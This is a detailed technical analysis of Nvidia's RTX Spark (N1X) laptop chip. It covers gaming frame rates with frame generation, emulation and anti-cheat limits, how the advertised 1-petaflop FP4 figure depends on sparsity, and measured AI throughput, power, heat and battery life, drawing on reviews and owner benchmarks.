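A frame rate of 100 frames per second could mean 100 rendered frames, or 50 with 2X frame generation, 25 with 4X or about 17 with 6X. Generated frames make the picture look smoother, but at 25 rendered frames per second the game still reacts to the player only every 40 milliseconds. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Laptop vs NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5060 Laptop* recommends at least 50 frames per second before turning on Multi Frame Generation. A game that reaches 100 with 2X generation just meets that minimum, and one that needs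 4X falls well short.

Laptop Mag's *RTX 5090 Laptop GPU performance* shows how much the techniques change frame rates in tests of an RTX 5090 laptop. All figures are frames per second at 1600p, a slightly higher resolution than 1440p.

| Game and settings | No DLSS | Upscaling only | Upscaling and frame generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077, ray tracing Medium | 73.8 | 76.1 | 226.5 |
| Cyberpunk 2077, ray tracing Ultra | 72.3 | 73.3 | 212.0 |
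| Monster Hunter Wilds, Ultra | 65.8 | 75.3 | 138.1 |

Frame generation tripled Cyberpunk's frame rate, but the game did not respond any faster. Monster Hunter Wilds uses an older version that adds one generated frame for each rendered one. With it on, the game displayed 138 frames per second but rendered only 69, down from 75 without it, because generating frames takes some of the graphics processor's time.

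Upscaling hardly helped in Cyberpunk, and Laptop Mag got almost the same result at 1080p without DLSS. The laptop's main processor was probably limiting the frame rate, since its workload is about the same at any resolution. This bottleneck could be more common on RTX Spark, whose processor is slower in single-thread work.

### Frame rates on RTX Spark and the DGX Spark

Most of the early frame rates reported for this chip design come from demonstrations, and some are guesses. Nvidia would not show frame rates at its June hands-on session, so *I just tested Nvidia RTX Spark laptops* (Tom's Guide) estimated them by eye. *Nvidia's RTX Spark is more impressive for gaming than I expected* (TechRadar, 2026) also estimated them by eye, from an HP laptop at the Gamescom trade fair.

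The Cyberpunk figures are for the DGX Spark under Linux. They come secondhand from 3DTested's *As expected, Nvidia's $3,999 mini AI supercomputer is terrible for gaming*, which cites a Reddit user for the lower figure.

| Game | Machine | Settings | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wake 2 | RTX Spark laptop, June demo | Ray tracing, upscaling, frame generation* | Over 100, by eye |
| Pragmata | RTX Spark laptop, June demo | Ray tracing, upscaling, frame generation* | Over 100, by eye |
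| Borderlands 4 | HP OmniBook Ultra 16, Gamescom demo | 2X frame generation | Over 60, by eye |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | DGX Spark | 1080p, Medium | About 50 |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | DGX Spark | 1080p, High, ray tracing Ultra, DLSS 4 with Multi Frame Generation | Over 175 |

\* As MySmartPrice's *Hands-On with Gaming on NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Laptops at Computex 2026* (2026) describes the demos of these games at the fair.

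None of these is a benchmark of a finished laptop. ComputerBase, HotHardware and Tom's Hardware ran game benchmarks for their launch reviews, and Timm also tried DLSS 5 in the basketball game NBA 2K27.

The demos show what Nvidia's claim probably means, but they don't confirm it. If Alan Wake 2 ran at 100 frames per second with 2X generation, the chip rendered about 50 of them, and it rendered fewer if the setting was higher. At 2X, Borderlands 4 running at just over 60 would mean little more than 30 rendered frames, although the true figure may have been higher, since people can't reliably tell 70 from 90 by eye.

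The two Cyberpunk results differ by a factor of three and a half, but the chip may have rendered slightly fewer frames in the faster run. With 4X frame generation, only about 44 of the 175 frames displayed each second would have been rendered. The faster run also used much more demanding settings, but upscaling made up for that. The software changed too, after a spokesperson suggested replacing Box64, a program that translates x86 code for Arm, with a rival called FEX. Laptop Mag's RTX 5090 laptop, which has a far more powerful graphics processor, reached 268 frames per second at 1080p with ray tracing on Ultra and frame generation. The DGX Spark reached about two thirds of that speed, which is respectable for an emulated game on a machine that Nvidia didn't build for gaming.

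The closest comparison for laptops is still a forecast from June, when Notebookcheck expected the N1X to perform between the laptop versions of the RTX 5070 and the RTX 5070 Ti. That range is fairly narrow, because the Ti is 23% faster on average, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Ti Laptop vs NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Laptop*. Cooling and power can affect speed more than the choice between those two chips. The maximum clock speed of a laptop RTX 5070 varies from 1,425 to 2,347 MHz between models, so "as fast as an RTX 5070 laptop" could describe machines with very different speeds.

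### Why it is slower than a desktop RTX 5070

The full N1X matches the desktop RTX 5070 in graphics cores, but almost everything around them is different.

| | N1X in a laptop | RTX 5070 Ti, laptop | RTX 5070, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cores | 6,144 | 5,888 | 6,144 |
| Memory | up to 128GB, shared | 12GB of its own | 12GB of its own |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s, shared | 672 GB/s | 672 GB/s |
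| Power | 45–80 W, with the processor | 60–115 W, graphics only | 250 W, graphics only |

**Memory bandwidth** is probably the biggest handicap. At 100 frames per second, the N1X can move at most 2.7GB per frame, and its CPU uses some of that for the game's own calculations. The desktop card can move 6.7GB per frame, all of it for graphics. The card also has 48MB of L2 cache, twice as much as the GB10, so it reads from memory less often. Upscaling should help the N1X a lot, because a frame with fewer pixels needs less data.

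Limited power lowers the clock speed. The graphics processor in the Lenovo laptop ran at about 2,000 MHz during a long AI session, a fifth below the desktop card's rated boost speed of 2,512 MHz. A game may lower it further, since games also keep the CPU busy and the two share the same 45 to 80 watts.

Emulation slows only the processor's part of the work, so its effect varies from game to game. The processor prepares each frame and the graphics processor draws it. Because they work in parallel, the slower of the two sets the frame rate. For example, a hypothetical game that needs 9 milliseconds of processor time and 14 of graphics time per frame runs at 71 frames per second. If emulation raises the processor time to 12 milliseconds, the frame rate stays the same. If upscaling then cuts the graphics time to 8 milliseconds, the emulated game reaches 83 frames per second, while a native version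 would reach 111.

An emulated game can fall short of 100 frames per second even when the graphics processor is fast enough. Frame generation hides this problem because generated frames need almost no work from the main processor, so demos that use it are a poor test of emulation.

In *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, for Gizmodo, Barr (2026) found that heavy programs, especially games, take longer to load than on any x86 machine, even after the first launch. Barr attributes the delay to the emulator's translation of x86 code.

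The N1X has an advantage in memory capacity. A laptop RTX 5070 with 8GB can run out of room for detailed textures in a demanding game, and the game then stutters or has to use blurrier ones. Even the 24GB Surface could give its graphics processor more than 8GB. But a game that needs 10GB gains nothing from 128GB, so someone buying mainly for games has little reason to pay for the larger versions.

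### Anti-cheat software and games that don't run

Many online games won't start, or won't let players join a match, unless an anti-cheat program is running. Several of these programs install a driver deep in Windows to detect cheating tools that hide from ordinary software. Prism can't translate drivers, so the maker of the anti-cheat program has to build an Arm version. Until then, players can be locked out of a game that the laptop could easily run.

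Nvidia and Microsoft worked on anti-cheat compatibility before the launch. Windows Central reported that anti-cheat developers were among the companies adapting their products to the chip, and Nvidia's list of partners includes Riot Games, KRAFTON and NetEase, which all make competitive online games. The day before the laptops went on sale, Chiappetta still listed "Some Anti-Cheat Incompatibility" among the chip's drawbacks.

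The best-known missing game is Call of Duty. *Spielen auf RTX Spark* (Schilling, 2026) reported that hundreds of games had support at launch but that Call of Duty would not until 2027. Its anti-cheat system, Ricochet, includes a Windows driver, which may explain the delay. The gap is especially awkward for the Surface Laptop Ultra because its maker, Microsoft, also owns the game's publisher.

| Game | Status | Reported by |
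|---|---|---|
| Call of Duty | Not supported until 2027 | Schilling, October |
| ARC Raiders, The Finals, Ubisoft games | Support confirmed before launch | Andreadis, August |
| Fortnite, Indiana Jones and the Great Circle | Smooth in Nvidia's demos | Windows Central, October |
| Alan Wake 2 | Native Arm version | Tom's Guide, June |
| Pragmata | Runs through emulation | Tom's Guide, June |
| Helldivers 2 | Crashed a prototype | Tom's Hardware, July |

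Confirmed support for ARC Raiders and The Finals is a good sign for compatibility, because both online shooters depend on anti-cheat software. In *ARC Raiders, THE FINALS, and Ubisoft game support confirmed for RTX Spark*, Andreadis (2026) expected early buyers to get comprehensive game support from the first day, which proved a little optimistic.

The crash in Helldivers 2 is weaker evidence because it happened on a prototype Surface with 24GB of memory that a TechPowerUp reader had obtained. Tom's Hardware reported that most of the reader's games ran, but with pauses of several seconds and a fluctuating graphics clock. In the 3DMark and Superposition benchmarks, the prototype roughly matched a desktop RTX 3060 or 3060 Ti, both much older cards. It came with drivers from November 2025, and a newer preview version made some results worse. The reader blamed the problems on that particular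 machine rather than the platform.

By October the complaints were milder. Barr mentions software bugs, slow loading and minor emulation problems, but says the Surface may be the best laptop of the year. Tom's Hardware found that Windows on Arm worked better on the Surface than ever.

Few specific fixes were reported between the launch and early December. Anyone who regularly plays a particular online game should look for a recent report of it running on an RTX Spark laptop before buying one. Single-player games are more likely to work, since most have no anti-cheat driver.

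### Why the verdicts differ

Tom's Hardware concluded that gaming "isn't its strong suit" after testing a top-end Surface, while TechRadar's *After more than a week of living and breathing Nvidia’s RTX Spark* praised how much AI, creative and gaming power fits into such a small space. Both outlets had attended the same Nvidia event in San Francisco, and they published their articles five days apart. They disagree partly about what to compare the chip with.

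TechRadar compares the N1X with Apple's M-series chips, which also combine the processor and graphics on one chip. By that standard, the N1X does very well in games. Notebookcheck expected the M5 Max to be ahead in creative programs, but thought Nvidia would win in games because of its better drivers. Chiappetta calls the N1X's graphics performance "class-leading", which makes most sense as a comparison with other chips that have built-in graphics.

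Tom's Hardware contrasts the N1X's game results, which it labels first impressions, with the chip's local AI performance. Few laptops offer as much memory for AI, but in games the N1X competes with ordinary gaming laptops, which have faster graphics memory and need no emulation. TweakPC likewise concludes from the German reviews that x86 machines with a separate graphics processor are clearly better value for games.

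Settings could widen the gap further. A reviewer who plays the Arm version of Alan Wake 2 with frame generation on would get a much better impression than one who plays emulated games without it.

In Windows Central's *The Surface Laptop Ultra's RTX GPU has the power to game*, Cale Hunt found Nvidia's demos very smooth, even though many of the games ran through Prism, and reported that Indiana Jones ran flawlessly. Hunt still tells dedicated PC gamers to look elsewhere. Killian likewise finds the HP's price hard to justify for anything other than local AI.

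Barr praises the Surface's speed on battery power, but portability is a weak reason to pay more for it. At 4.5 pounds, the Surface is slightly heavier than the Lenovo Legion 5i gaming laptop, and Razer's Blade 16 is thinner and only marginally heavier. An RTX Spark laptop makes more sense for someone who needs it for AI or creative work anyway and would also like to play games on it.

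## Why measured speed falls short of 1 petaflop

A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The ASUS mini PC that generated 13.1 tokens per second with Qwen3.8 27B needed less than one trillion operations per second to do so. Nvidia's figure is accurate as a peak, and owners of GB10 desktops have reached it in tests. But it applies to a kind of arithmetic that the chip does especially fast and that most programs use little or not at all, and laptops give the chip much less electrical power than those desktops.

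### What Nvidia counts

Nvidia advertises "up to 1 petaflop" of FP4 performance for RTX Spark. An FP4 number has four bits, one for the sign and three that select one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Circuits that multiply such short numbers are small, so a chip can fit many more of them than 16-bit circuits.

The figure also assumes sparsity. Nvidia describes the GB10's petaflop as a theoretical FP4 figure "using the sparsity feature" in a footnote to the DGX Spark's specifications. A reply in *1PFLOP*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gives the same definition.

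Sparsity here means skipping multiplications by zero. The Tensor cores can do this only if the zeros follow a pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four neighboring weights are zero. If the four weights are 3, 0, 0 and −1.5, the chip stores the 3, the −1.5 and their positions, and multiplies only those two by the matching inputs, halving the time. Nvidia still counts all four multiplications, which doubles the chip's rating.

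To benefit from sparse FP4, a developer has to set half of a model's weights to zero in the right pattern and usually train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. Few models that people download for their own computers come in this form. People also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but those skip whole experts, and most of the weights they use are nonzero. Tom's Hardware considers sparse FP4 a narrow use case and the petaflop "mostly marketing".

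Nvidia sometimes leaves out the qualifications. At a briefing in Tokyo on 2 November, Masataka Osaki, the head of Nvidia in Japan, described the laptops' chip as performing a thousand trillion operations per second. A listener could easily mistake this figure for the speed of ordinary AI software.

### Owners who tested the claim

*GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a post on the same forum, describes the most direct test, which uses a small program written to measure the Tensor cores' top speed. The program keeps all its numbers in registers, the tiny storage areas next to the arithmetic units, so the chip never waits for memory.

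The author's DGX Spark reached 1,014 to 1,022 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 511 trillion without it. Owners of other GB10 machines then ran the program with sparsity, and their results ranged from 973 trillion on another DGX Spark to 1,008 trillion on HP's version, with ASUS and Lenovo machines in between.

These results fit a simple formula. The GB10's graphics processor has 48 blocks of 128 graphics cores, and the measurements imply that each block performs 4,096 FP4 operations per clock cycle. At the 2.6 GHz that the author observed, that makes:

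48 × 4,096 × 2.6 billion = 511 trillion operations per second

Sparsity doubles the chip's 511 trillion operations per second to 1,022 trillion. With sparsity, the chip reaches 1 petaflop at about 2.54 GHz, but without it the chip would need to run at more than 5 GHz, far above its maximum of 3 GHz. The full N1X has the same number of graphics cores, so its 1-petaflop figure must include sparsity too.

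Real programs also have to move numbers in and out of memory. With CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of fast matrix code, one developer measured about 375 trillion operations per second in FP4 without sparsity, and only with matrices of a favorable shape. *SM121 CUTLASS Kernel Optimization Results*, by another developer, reports 356 trillion for the same shape. The smaller multiplications typical of mixture-of-experts models ran at only 120 to 154 trillion.

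Software can halve the speed again by using the wrong Tensor core instruction. One instruction packs two FP4 numbers into each byte, while another gives each number its own byte. The second is the obvious starting point for someone writing code by hand, according to the forum post, but it runs at half the speed of the first.

### What remains in 8-bit and 16-bit formats

Many AI programs calculate in 8 or 16 bits, even when they store the model's weights in 4 bits. *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, another forum thread, includes a test of the GB10 in many formats, and StorageReview measured its speed in two of them with matrix multiplications.

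| Arithmetic on the GB10 | Trillion operations per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 with sparsity | 973–1,022 | *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)* |
| FP4 without sparsity | 486–511 | *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)* |
| FP4 without sparsity | 427 | *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark* |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 214 | *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark* |
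| 8-bit (FP8) | 208 | StorageReview |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 213 | *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark* |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 100 | StorageReview |
| 32-bit, on the ordinary graphics cores | up to 31 (specification) | Wccftech |

The lower FP4 result probably reflects a lower clock speed. The formula above gives about 2.17 GHz for 427 trillion operations per second. One participant in the thread points out that chips can often hold the clock speeds used for such ratings only briefly.

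The two 16-bit results are harder to reconcile. Nvidia's Tensor cores normally do 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 8-bit, but the thread shows the same speed for both. The thread's result for TF32 was 53 trillion. TF32 usually runs at half the 16-bit speed, which suggests a 16-bit speed of about 107 trillion and makes StorageReview's 100 trillion more believable. That figure also matches the estimate Willison cites for the DGX Spark.

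A program that calculates in 16 bits can reach only about a tenth of the advertised speed, even if it uses the chip perfectly.

### The peak in a laptop, and with the smaller chip

Nobody appears to have published the same test on an N1X, but one desktop result comes close to laptop conditions. An owner of ASUS's GB10 desktop lowered its clock speed to 1.99 GHz and measured 780 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 390 trillion without. The graphics processor in Weng's Lenovo laptop ran at about 2 GHz during a long AI session. At that speed, the laptop's peak would be about 0.8 petaflops with sparsity. It could reach 1 petaflop in short bursts if its clock speed rises above 2.54 GHz.

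The smaller N1X very likely never reaches 1 petaflop. Its 5,120 graphics cores make 40 blocks instead of 48, so it would need about 3.05 GHz, slightly more than the GB10's maximum. At the same clock speed as the full chip, it has 83% of the peak:

| Clock speed | Full N1X, with / without sparsity | Smaller N1X, with / without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 GHz | 1,022 / 511 | 852 / 426 |
| 2.0 GHz | 786 / 393 | 655 / 328 |

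Nvidia advertises a single figure for the whole platform, "up to" 1 petaflop (1,000 trillion operations per second), but not every laptop can reach it. The $2,599 Surface has a calculated maximum of about five sixths of that speed.

### How much of it a language model uses

At two operations per active parameter for each token, Qwen3.8 27B writing 13.1 tokens per second needs:

2 × 27 billion × 13.1 = 0.71 trillion operations per second

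This is 0.07% of a petaflop. The next table repeats the calculation for other results.

| Task | Speed | Trillion operations per second | Share of 1 petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS mini PC writing, one request | 13.1 tokens/s | 0.71 | 0.07% |
| ASUS mini PC writing, eight requests | 40 tokens/s | 2.2 | 0.2% |
| Surface reading a long prompt, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 687 tokens/s | 4.5 for the weights, 32 with attention | 0.5%, or 3% with attention |
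| Lenovo reading a long prompt, Qwen3.8 27B | 1,033 tokens/s | 56 | 6% |
| Surface generating images, Flux 2 Small | 1.6 seconds each | 82 | 8% |

Including attention, Qwen3-Coder needs an average of 46 billion operations per token for such a long prompt, seven times as many as its 3.3 billion active parameters alone require. The Lenovo figure leaves out attention, so the true share is somewhat higher. The image figure assumes four steps at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which is a guess about the test settings.

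**Generating text for one user** can never use much more than 0.1% of the petaflop, whatever the model. At 273 GB/s, the chip can read about 546 billion four-bit weights per second. Each weight is used in two operations, for a total of about 1.1 trillion operations per second. A larger model takes longer per token but does proportionally more arithmetic, so the number of operations per second stays the same. One forum user gets up to 120 tokens per second on a GB10 from Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. That is nine times as fast as the ASUS runs the 27B model, but both perform about 0.7 trillion operations per second.

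Other chips also normally use only a small share of their rated speed. Nvidia rates the desktop RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity, and its memory delivers 1,792 GB/s. By the same calculation, it uses at most 0.2% of its rating when generating text for one user, although it does so far faster than an RTX Spark machine.

The share of memory bandwidth in use is a better measure here. On GB10 machines, the forum program measured memory speeds of 200 to 213 GB/s, well below the rated 273 GB/s. The ASUS mini PC was already reading about 210 GB of weights per second, so faster arithmetic would have helped it little.

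According to the forum post, the chip reaches its maximum arithmetic speed at about 450 tokens per batch when using four-bit weights and FP4 arithmetic without sparsity. A long prompt easily supplies that many tokens, which is why the Lenovo used about 80 times as much computing power for reading as the ASUS did for writing.

The Lenovo used 6% of 1 petaflop, which looks low for a task that depends on computing power. Half of that petaflop requires sparsity, which the model doesn't have. At about 2,000 MHz, the laptop's peak without sparsity is 390 trillion operations per second, and it used 14% of that. Real matrix code runs below the peak, and some programs slow it further by converting four-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying them. If the Lenovo's software did that, the realistic limit was around 100 trillion operations per second, and the laptop used more than half of it.

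### What the figure is good for

The petaflop figure has some value for people who process long documents, generate images, fine-tune models or serve many users at once. Nvidia reasonably links the DGX Spark's petaflop to fast prompt processing and a shorter wait for the first token.

Nvidia rates its other recent chips in the same way, so the petaflop figure can be used to compare them with the N1X. The desktop RTX 5070 is rated at 988 trillion operations per second, almost the same as the N1X, so the two should perform similarly on work that depends on the Tensor cores, though the desktop card can hold higher clock speeds. But the ratings don't reflect the card's faster memory, which should let it generate text much faster.

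Comparing the petaflop figure with 16-bit figures for other companies' chips can greatly exaggerate Nvidia's advantage. StorageReview measured 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the GB10, less than twice the theoretical maximum of nearly 60 trillion for AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395. Dividing a petaflop by AMD's 16-bit figure would suggest that Nvidia's chip is 17 times as fast.

Some owners doubt that FP4 is worth using. *FP4 on DGX Spark* argues that both the speed gains and the accuracy fall short. It calculates that a model with 3 billion active parameters could in theory write 45.5 tokens per second at 16 bits and 91 at 8 bits, but the speeds measured in vLLM were 28.8 and about 46. It considers the 4-bit limit of 182 unreachable, reports worse results in math tests with FP4, and recommends FP8 whenever the model fits in memory.

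Nvidia says its NVFP4 format loses less than 1% in accuracy compared with FP8. Both could be right, because a small average loss across several benchmarks can include a larger loss in mathematics. The speed results come from early 2026 software and may be out of date, since an NVFP4 model of similar size reached the 120 tokens per second mentioned above, with help from multi-token prediction. Trying both formats is easy enough with a 27B model on a 64GB laptop, but a 120B model fits only at about four bits.

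### Power and clock speed in the laptops

The Surface's power limit seems to be at or above the top of Nvidia's 45-to-80-watt range for laptops. Sohail (2026), in *RTX Spark To Encourage Industry Towards Lighter Laptops*, reported in June that Microsoft was aiming for 110 watts. The Cinebench result leaked before the launch showed a sustained limit of 80 watts and a short-term limit of 95, so Microsoft may have changed its plans, or the 110 watts may include other parts of the laptop.

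| Machine | Power | Graphics clock speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 140 W limit for the chip | about 2,600 MHz | Short FP4 test |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n | 41 W on average, graphics only | about 2,000 MHz | Three hours with a coding agent |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 80 W sustained, 95 W briefly | not reported | Leaked processor benchmark |

The laptops lose less speed than their power limits suggest. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the square of the voltage, so the last few hundred megahertz take a lot of extra power. A desktop at 140 watts has 75% more power than a laptop at 80 watts, but Nvidia told ComputerBase that this brings at most 15% more performance. Thinner laptops lose more speed once the limit gets very low, because memory and other parts of the chip need a certain amount of power at any clock speed.

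A 45-watt laptop would lose the most speed in prompt processing, image generation and games, which depend on clock speed. It might generate text almost as fast as an 80-watt laptop.

### Heat and noise

The Lenovo's graphics processor peaked at 67°C during Weng's three-hour session, a moderate temperature for a laptop under load. But its power draw averaged only 41 watts, partly because an AI agent pauses between steps. Rendering a long animation would keep the chip busier and probably hotter.

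Tom's Hardware's review of the Surface lists "lots of fan noise" among the reasons to avoid it and attributes the laptop's high weight to the cooling that the chip needs. The noise matters to anyone who records audio or leaves an agent running in a shared office.

A desktop can be quieter than a laptop despite its higher power limit, because it has room for larger fans and heat sinks. Nvidia declares that the DGX Spark produces 29 decibels (about as loud as a whisper) at the user's position with the graphics processor at full load in a 25°C room, and 13 decibels when idle. Someone who wants to run agents overnight may be better off with a small desktop.

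### Speed on battery

Windows laptops with a separate graphics card usually slow down a lot when unplugged, because the processor and the card together can need more power than the battery can safely deliver. At 80 watts or less, the N1X should have much less trouble with this.

Tom's Guide's *I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same*, published a week before the launch, supports that. It tested Nvidia's claim that performance is the same on and off the charger. The reviewer, Jason England, expected to disprove the claim and was "swiftly proven wrong". Barr also praised the Surface's speed on battery.

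Other RTX Spark laptops may behave differently from these two, because makers set their own power limits for battery use and Windows' power-saving modes can lower them further. A lower limit should slow games and long prompts the most and text generation the least.

### Battery life

Running at full speed also drains the battery quickly. Most airlines restrict batteries larger than 100 watt-hours, so laptop makers stay below that size. Even a 100 watt-hour battery would last only 75 minutes with the chip drawing 80 watts, or two hours and 13 minutes at 45 watts, and less with the screen and other parts drawing power too.

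In *Ray tracing ate 10% of my battery every 10 minutes*, Hunt (2026) reports that playing with ray tracing on a Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n drained the battery at a rate that would empty it in about 100 minutes. The battery holds at most 100 watt-hours, so the whole laptop must have drawn no more than 60 watts on average, which means the chip was running well below 80 watts.

Local AI work is nearly as demanding. At an average of 41 watts, the Lenovo's graphics processor alone would have used 123 watt-hours in Weng's three-hour session, more than any ordinary laptop battery holds.

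The N1X evidently uses much less power under light loads, at least in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft's figure of up to 15 hours of video on the Surface implies that the entire laptop averages less than 7 watts, and its figure of 12 hours of web browsing implies just over 8 watts at most.

Nvidia's promise of "all-day battery life" is plausible for documents, browsing and video, but the battery won't last through a day of running models or playing games. Chiappetta calls the chip's battery life decent, and Tom's Hardware says the Surface's "could be better".
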